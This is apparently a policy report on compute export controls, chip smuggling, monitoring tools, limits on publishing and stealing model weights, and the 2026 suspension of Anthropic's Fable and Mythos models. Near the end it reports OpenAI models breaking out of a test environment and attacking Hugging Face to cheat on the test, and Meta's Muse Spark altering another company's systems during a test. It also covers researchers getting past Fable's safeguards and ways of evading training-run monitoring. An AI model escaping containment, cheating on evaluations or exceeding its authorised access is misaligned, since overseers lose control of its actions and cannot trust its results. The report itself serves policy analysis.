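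Trade records offer a separate check on enforcement. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found a similar mismatch in Taiwan's figures. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in Taiwan's records as a sale to Malaysia.

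Such gaps are normal to some extent, and the trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. Using these figures and private data, they conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

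| Estimate | What it covers | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 | Press reports, with online listings as a check |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled through 2025, counted in H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 | Indictments and press reports, plus an allowance for undetected cases |
| Epoch AI | Smuggling through Malaysia, 2024–25 | More than $3 billion | Trade records |
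| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China by late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Trade records and private supply-chain data |

The last figure, 1.5 gigawatts, is harder to compare with the others. Grok 4's training used about 1.26 kilowatts per H100, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure covers almost a year more, and newer chips do more work with the same power. All the estimates draw on public reports or trade data, so they share some evidence, but they leave little doubt that smuggling has been large.

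### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

Prosecutors have pursued some prominent people in the industry. In March 2026 the American authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred in total. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse Aperia's chief executive, who has pleaded not guilty, of running a smuggling operation. Aperia was among the first companies in Southeast Asia to become an official cloud partner of Nvidia.

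A third company, Megaspeed, is based in Singapore, has close ties to China, and reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked on the chips at the American government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many were there. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating.

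In 2025 the Financial Times reported that dealers had sold $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips in China despite the ban, and Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). On 3 December 2026, after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

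Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that he learned in 2024 of the government's investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list at least five months later, in June 2025. Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). Senators from both parties were unconvinced. The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

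Huang's defence has some merit, because a manufacturer can't follow every server through several resellers. But Grunewald points out that in most of these cases a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. Sellers could have asked more questions before filling those orders. They have since become more cautious. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro have told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders. The government and the industry could evidently have enforced the controls more strictly, and a prosecution now won't recover the chips that have already reached China.

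### Renting the chips instead

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips legally by renting them abroad. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was based in China. That distinction meant little in Megaspeed's case, since Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as security. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

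American officials have been slow to deal with Chinese companies renting chips abroad. In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to this gap in the controls, they were still working out how the companies did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Their main response is the November rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents as a way to bring remote use into line with the rules on physical shipments.

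The rule applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about whether past arrangements were legal contestable, so courts may have to settle them.

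"Significant" means more than 12 million units of the bureau's performance measure, or about 760 H100s, either at one data centre or across several that work as one. That is tiny compared with a frontier cluster but enough to train some important models. At a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take six to nine months to perform the 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-4.7. A Chinese developer that rented the whole allowance at one foreign data centre could therefore train a similar model without the company renting out the chips needing a licence. Another gap, which Nanos and colleagues mention, is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

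How the November rule applies depends on who knows what about the customer. The 2023 executive order included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the Trump administration revoked the order. The November rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out where a large customer's parent company is based, but this is narrower than a general duty to identify everyone who rents a lot of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some such duty the government can't enforce its existing policies or even learn how companies get round them.

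Ansari thinks cloud companies could soon introduce proper checks on who owns and runs each customer and what it wants the computing power for. They could also keep a running total of the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning when the total approaches a legal threshold, without reading any code or data. But a customer can divide its work among several cloud companies or countries, and each company sees only its own share. To detect this, governments would have to arrange for cloud companies to combine their records, which would intrude much more on ordinary customers than a check by one provider.

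### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Those who think the controls worked can point out that China has much less computing power than the five largest American users combined. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025, legal and illegal, were equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million, and the five largest American users together had about 6 million. Controls on chipmaking equipment have also made it expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers, and Chinese chips come with unreliable, poorly documented software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for the next few years. The smuggling suggests that they want more chips than they can get legally.

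Sceptics can point out that Chinese developers have published most of the capable open-weight models and have stayed only months behind the best closed ones, both on general tests and at attacking simulated networks. If the aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming freely available, four years of controls have not achieved it.

Supporters of the controls answer that models trained on chips that evaded the controls don't show how well strictly enforced controls would work. Financing documents in China suggest that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, although Moonshot disputes them. With stricter enforcement, the company might have published its models later or not at all. Distillation from American models may also have made up for missing chips. But part of the difference in computing power between American and Chinese companies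 would exist without any controls, because American companies have much more money to spend. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed under different rules.

A rough calculation suggests why a large difference in chips can coexist with only a small one in published models. Training a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 2,000 H100s for three months. Final training runs accounted for 23% of development compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, so with all the experiments included, the project might need 9,000 to 17,000 chips for those three months. That is less than 1% of what China had at the end of 2025. Even if the authorities had stopped 97% of the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate, about 20,000 chips would have got through, in addition to those China bought legally or made itself.

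Chip controls can hold back a country's AI industry and limit how many users its companies serve without preventing a few determined developers from training a model useful to criminals. The controls should have more effect as open-weight models grow. A training run the size of Grok 4's, with 100,000 H100s for 100 days, would take a noticeable share of China's chips, and Chinese developers would have to choose between training such a model and serving their customers. Attackers would then wait longer for the strongest downloadable models, but could still use the existing ones.

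### How ready the verification tools are

Better tools might make chip controls and a future training limit easier to enforce. In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty such tools on a four-point scale from speculative to ready to use. The table lists five that monitor how people use compute.

| Tool | What it could reveal | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer used and for how long | Ready now | They cover one provider and no privately owned chips |
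| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is training AI | Ready now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against deliberate disguise |
| Customer identification | Who is renting computing power | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are | Ready now for rough detection | Other scientific computing looks similar |
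| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has done | Needs research and development | No working prototype exists |

The monitoring tools available now work best on developers who aren't trying to hide their training runs. Workload-classification software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that figure was measured under cooperative conditions. Power monitoring is useful mainly for the biggest runs. Training Grok 4 used about 3 million kilowatt-hours a day, which would be hard to conceal. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 a day, which an inspector could easily mistake for a climate simulation or another ordinary job. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for power monitoring.

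Metering would give much stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's software might tamper with them. Other designs would put thousands of tiny locks across the chip, or seal it in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and four more years before enough chips have it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it will have fallen about 300,000-fold after five and a half years, the shortest time in that estimate. A small office could then train a model as capable as today's frontier models, whose training the meters were designed to detect.

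Location checks might arrive sooner, because they need a secret key in the chip and some software, not a new kind of processor. A trusted server sends the chip a question and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Regular checks could have shown whether Megaspeed's chips were still in Southeast Asia, but not that Alibaba was using them over the internet. Ansari notes that the export controls themselves provide no way to verify where a chip goes after its sale.

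For now, the only option left is to send people to data centres to count the chips. This needs no new technology, but it went badly in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia was looking for chips it had sold, so it had an interest in finding them, and outsiders still can't tell from its statements how many it found. Inspectors independent of the seller would be more credible. Rival governments may not be able to count all of each other's chips, because either side may keep some in military sites that it won't open to the other. Barnett suggests that if they don't trust any form of monitoring, they could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm it, though nobody could then use them.

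Ansari doesn't think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves traces, so that a government that cheats runs a high risk of exposure. This is a sensible standard for a treaty between states that fear exposure, but it gives less protection against a smuggler who has already sold the chips and closed the company.

### Hidden training at many small sites

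Rahman concluded from a model in May 2026 that a developer could hide a training run by spreading it over many sites, each too small to need registration. The estimated hardware cost is $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

Barnett's main remedy is to make operators register any cluster with a lot of memory, as well as any with a lot of computing power. Each small site has to hold part or all of the model in memory while training it, so a limit on memory makes unregistered sites less useful. A regulator could also lower the limit on computing power, but it would then have to supervise even more small organisations. Barnett also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic between sites, but notes that skilled operators might get round this.

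The other countermeasures focus on the people and payments involved in buying and running chips. An organisation that buys tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips leaves invoices and bank transfers, and somebody has to install and maintain the machines. Rahman therefore recommends forensic accounting, chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. These work best when chips have a paper trail, which smuggled chips often lack. There may already be hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in China, and a worldwide training limit would need the Chinese government's help to find them because foreign inspectors would not know where to look. New chips are much easier to track because they come from a few factories, but every year that governments don't track them adds to the number they would later have to find.

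Criminals have little reason to train a model in secret while they can download a good one for free. A company or government might do so, and if it then published the weights, the model's abilities could reveal the secret training run. The authorities might then be able to punish the developer, but they could not recall the model.

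## How well limits on publishing and stealing weights hold

A government that can't stop a training run can still try to keep developers from publishing the finished weights and thieves from stealing them. Governments have so far placed few legal limits on publication, and security against theft depends almost entirely on the companies.

### An export control that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American rule to put model weights on the export control list. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models or closed models below that threshold, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

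The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that, for now, the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to steal weights when better ones were free. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time somebody published a stronger open one.

Even without these exemptions, the rule would not have covered most of the models that now worry officials. The leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026 used about a twentieth of the threshold compute, and even GPT-5, a closed model, probably fell below it.

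Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The episode therefore provides no evidence of how well such a control works against people who try to evade it. Just Security expects that a version covering open models would be "porous and ineffective" and would disrupt innovation. It would prefer that developers choose how to release each model according to the risk.

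### Why publication ends export control

American export law covers intangible "technology" as well as goods. As Lawfare explains, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the law excludes published information, which anyone can get and pass on freely. Open weights generally qualify as published once the developer posts them.

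The exemption also has a practical basis. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a port, but a file on a public website is available in every country at once. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. In the best-known case, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon in the 1990s, and programmers got round the rule by printing the code in books, which they could legally export. The government had given up most of the controls by 2000.

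Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If so, controls have to target something a government can still withhold. This could be chips, access to closed models that a developer might distil, or the weights themselves between the end of training and publication.

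The US government already has a quick way to restrict American developers in that period. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It has used such letters to block chip sales, and in June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic about two closed models. The law seems to apply more clearly to weights than to hosted access. According to the Harvard Law Review, recent regulations suggest that letting a foreigner use a hosted model does not count as "releasing" it, but letting foreign employees work directly with the weights might.

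If officials knew about an American release in time, such a letter could delay it. The letter would have little force against a Chinese developer, whose weights were never in the United States.

### Whether weights are speech

A law requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

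The argument that the First Amendment protects publishing weights draws on the same disputes about encryption. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers likewise publish weights partly so that other researchers can study and build on them.

The argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the developer meant by them. A training algorithm set the numbers, and people mostly want them because they make a machine work. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also considers whether weights are speech. The answer depends largely on whether a court looks at what weights express or at what they do. Even if weights are speech, a court might allow some limits. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was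 speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

A licensing requirement is harder to defend than a punishment after the fact, because it stops people from publishing even though no court has yet found that they did wrong. Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. The court must then rule promptly.

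A review scheme for weights might give an agency, say, 30 days to test a model after the developer submits it. If the agency did nothing, the developer could publish. To stop the release, the agency would have to show a judge that the model could give serious help with a narrow list of harms, such as making a biological weapon. These protections would make the scheme easier to defend in court, but they would also weaken it. Thirty days is short for a laboratory study, and it is hard to prove what a future attacker might do. Congress would probably have to pass a new law first, since courts expect an agency to have clear authority for a rule with such large economic effects.

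### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials had considered acting against Chinese open-weight models well before the summer of 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from the previous year. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, and drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all four. In June 2026 the government was still holding off on listing DeepSeek, and it had not updated the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade (MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity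 List action* (2026)).

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. On 20 July, Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again, partly because some of its opponents had left the government. One person familiar with the discussions expected slower measures than a ban, such as purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

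Later that week, senior officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The administration still supported open weights in general and treated small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but it objected to covert distillation through fraudulent accounts (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips (The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*).

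Some experts, including Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball of OpenAI, doubted that distillation explained much of Kimi K3's performance (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Ball's doubts are more telling because OpenAI competes with Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer. The accusation that Moonshot distilled the model also has little to do with misuse. A rule against distilled models would block harmless ones and still allow dangerous models trained without distillation.

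Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter against restrictions on 24 July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the first list (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but OpenAI soon signed (TechRadar, *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned.

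No ban on Chinese open-weight models followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of such models on the Entity List over distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese models. Its recommendations fall under headings such as building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, and imposing costs on illicit extraction.

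Indirect pressure may have done more to slow releases. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the November rule on renting chips abroad, together with tighter defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, is delaying releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives a similar account. These reports are early, and the first appeared only a week after the rule took effect, so ordinary delays could explain some of the slowdown. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month.

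### A safety review that leaves out open models

In August 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new frontier models, in which developers can submit closed models to the government before release. The framework is unpublished, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reports that American companies' open-weight models are exempt.

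Exempting models with published weights from government review before release is hard to justify as protection against misuse, because review matters most for models that nobody can recall. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would therefore escape review. A developer could also avoid review deliberately by publishing its model's weights.

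Testers can remove an open model's safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, as Thinking Machines did with its own models. The result would help the developer decide whether to publish. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to supporters of the exemption, who often say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave them out.

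Including American open models in the review would still leave out Chinese ones, whose developers have little reason to volunteer. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring every model to pass safety tests before it can enter the American market. MacCarthy supports a similar condition and thinks it would give the United States more influence in talks with China. Such a requirement would affect Chinese developers because they evidently want American customers. But people could still download a model that failed the tests from somewhere else.

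### What an American ban could reach

A ban could act on several parties, and those it would reach most easily are the least likely to misuse a model.

| Target | Can American law reach it? | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies and contractors | Yes, and Congress has already acted | Almost none |
| American companies' own use | Yes, though it is hard to see | Almost none |
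| American download sites and cloud companies | Yes | Some, mainly on people without their own hardware |
| Copies people have already downloaded | Only by finding each one | Almost none |
| Download sites and cloud companies abroad | Only with other governments' help | Almost none without that help |

In December 2025, Congress's annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma (2026) says in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, because a ban on downloading might not be lawful. Such rules may protect the government from flaws hidden in a model, but they don't stop criminals from using it.

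A ban on private companies using Chinese open-weight models would be harder to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee found that these models are already common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. A business can run one on its own machines, or buy software without knowing which model it uses. Even if every business obeyed, the ban would do little to prevent misuse because, as Amodei points out, legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing the models.

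The third row is the most promising. MacCarthy argues that people usually get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. His argument is stronger for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 16 H200 chips, which few people own, so someone who couldn't rent them from an American cloud company would have to find a foreign one, which might deter a novice.

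A ban would be much less of an obstacle to a criminal group. The weights fit on a portable drive, so anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy compares the problem with gun control, which works well in many countries although some criminals still get guns, and with copyright infringement. Copyright infringement is the closer comparison because weights, unlike guns, can be copied, and it is still very common after decades of enforcement.

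Axios reports that putting Moonshot or DeepSeek on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence, but the list mainly restricts what American companies may supply to a listed firm. Its most lasting effect on open weights would probably be to make it harder for the developer to get chips for its next model. Even that may not prevent new releases. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face was using its GLM-5.2 model in July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month.

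MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and customers are the real enforcement problem, and proposes cooperation, above all with China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, another proposal from the summer, also combines testing with restrictions on Chinese models. Any such plan depends heavily on what the Chinese government decides.

### Whether China will restrict releases

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Webster thinks some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a promise that open releases would continue. The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, and Xi next called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

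Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop the country's companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise. It must therefore have considered the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, and it had reasons to welcome them. Open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and helped Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own hardware. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, has said openness is necessary for now to get people to use its models.

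Webster thinks fear of political dissent is unlikely to change the government's mind, because anyone who used a model to organise protests would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He considers a threat to China's own computer networks a more plausible reason. He wrote this in August, shortly after British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking.

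That reassurance has since weakened, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have come much closer to the leading closed models and their developers still published them. Either the Chinese government tolerates more risk than Webster's reasoning might suggest, or it hasn't kept up with how fast the models are improving.

In July Uren noted that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and predicted that the "golden age" of frequent releases was ending. In September Sharma reported that Beijing was considering controls on the weights of Chinese developers' most advanced models. By early December Uren's prediction hadn't come true.

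Such controls might not be designed to prevent misuse. Sharma compares open weights with the cheap telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to developing countries, which left them dependent on Huawei for later equipment. A government that thinks this way might hold back its best weights for commercial or military advantage and keep publishing older ones that are still good enough for a criminal to use. If the controls let developers publish a model inside China but not abroad, copies would probably leave the country within hours.

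China and the United States planned to begin talks on AI safety in September, and Xi visited the White House that month. Hedlin pointed out at the time that surprisingly little of the public debate before the visit had been about open-weight models.

### Stolen and leaked weights

A limit on publishing a model's weights works only if the developer can keep them from being stolen. In 2024 RAND described 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security, based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

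| RAND's level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND thought that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. A company that wants to keep a model from ordinary criminals should therefore aim for the third security level. The fourth and fifth levels matter mostly for rivalry between states.

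Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described more than 100 security controls. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most insiders. Anthropic did not promise that it would stop a state that targeted the company specifically, so the goal was close to RAND's third level. Outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's own claims about how well such controls work, partly because a detailed description would help a thief.

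One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because weights are much larger than the text a model sends to customers. The time needed to copy them out over a network is

t = S / r

where S is the size of the weights and r is the rate at which data can leave. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. At a gigabit a second, copying it takes a little over two hours. If the company allows only 10 megabits a second, copying takes about nine days, which gives its staff far more time to notice. The limit doesn't help if someone copies the files onto a drive inside the building.

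Some of the best-known leaks of private weights came from people who had permission to use them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks about a week later. In January 2024, someone working for a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. These cases suggest that giving weights only to verified users may not prevent leaks, since Meta and Mistral had also chosen who received theirs.

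Hackers have also got into the developers' own networks. In 2023 an intruder read messages on an internal OpenAI forum but reportedly didn't reach the systems that held its models. In the breach of July 2026, as Uren describes it, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment by hacking the company's own infrastructure, and then attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They didn't target weights, but security teams now have to regard the models they test as possible intruders.

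Thefts can go undetected, and a company that discovers one may not announce it, so the short list of public cases doesn't show that weights are safe. The harm from a theft depends on what the thief does next. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, which adds a dangerous user but doesn't help novices or gangs. A criminal group would get a model several months ahead of the best open-weight one. If a thief posts the weights online, the effect is the same as if the developer had published them with no safety review.

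### How to tell whether a release limit works

A release limit has the best chance if the developers able to train a dangerous model all agree to it. That is still a small number of companies, but one exception is enough to defeat the agreement. Suppose n developers could publish a model with some dangerous capability, and each has a chance q of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them publishes is

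P = (1 − q)^n

If six developers each have a 10% chance of releasing their model's weights, the chance that none of them does is 53%. If falling costs double the number of developers to twelve, that chance drops to 28%. Halving each developer's chance of release to 5% would bring it back to 54%. An agreement therefore has to become stricter or cover more companies to keep giving the same protection. In practice, the decisions aren't independent, because one release makes the next seem less harmful, and a company may hold back if its rivals do.

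The clearest sign that the agreement works would be a longer capability lag in the abilities it covers. For example, developers might agree not to publish any model that can build a working attack on a current browser, but keep publishing models that are good at mathematics. Testers would measure the lag in both abilities before and after the agreement.

Comparing the two lags helps separate the agreement's effect from other things that slow down open-weight models, including the November chip rule. If the lag in building browser attacks grew from 6 months to 14 while the lag in mathematics stayed at 4, the agreement would account for most of the extra eight months. If the lag in mathematics also grew by eight months, a shortage of chips would be the more likely cause. Testers would have to measure each model after removing its safeguards, because a developer could otherwise comply by training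 it to refuse.

Nobody can run this test yet because no such agreement exists. A smaller agreement could start with a few Chinese and American developers, who would tell each other before publishing a model above an agreed level of capability and let both governments test it. The results would first become informative when a model failed those government tests. If its developer then kept the weights private and no other company published a similar model for a year, that would be better evidence for release limits than anything available so far.

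## How well limits on access to hosted models have been enforced

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours but can't recall published weights. In June 2026 the American government forced a company to switch off a hosted model, the most drastic use of access control so far. Developers also block requests and ban accounts every day, but outsiders know about this mainly from what developers choose to publish.

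### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which had strict safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted defenders. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme.

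On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use two of its models, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, although Anthropic had given the government a preview before the release (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

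The reported reason was that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards and obtained help with software flaws.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

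The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, who had led White House AI policy, said Amazon's researchers had made "a cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its security, which might take a few weeks (Axios, *Scoop*).

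Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only minor flaws. In its later tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody ever gets past.

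Nearly 150 security experts sided with the company in an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said they concerned defensive work and not mass exploitation of the model (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't fully check Sacks's account. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI makes such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the shutdown is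 hard to justify by the quality of the safeguards alone.

### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The government issued the order through the same kind of letter it sends to chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the order's breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters typically named particular foreign buyers, whereas this one covered all foreigners.

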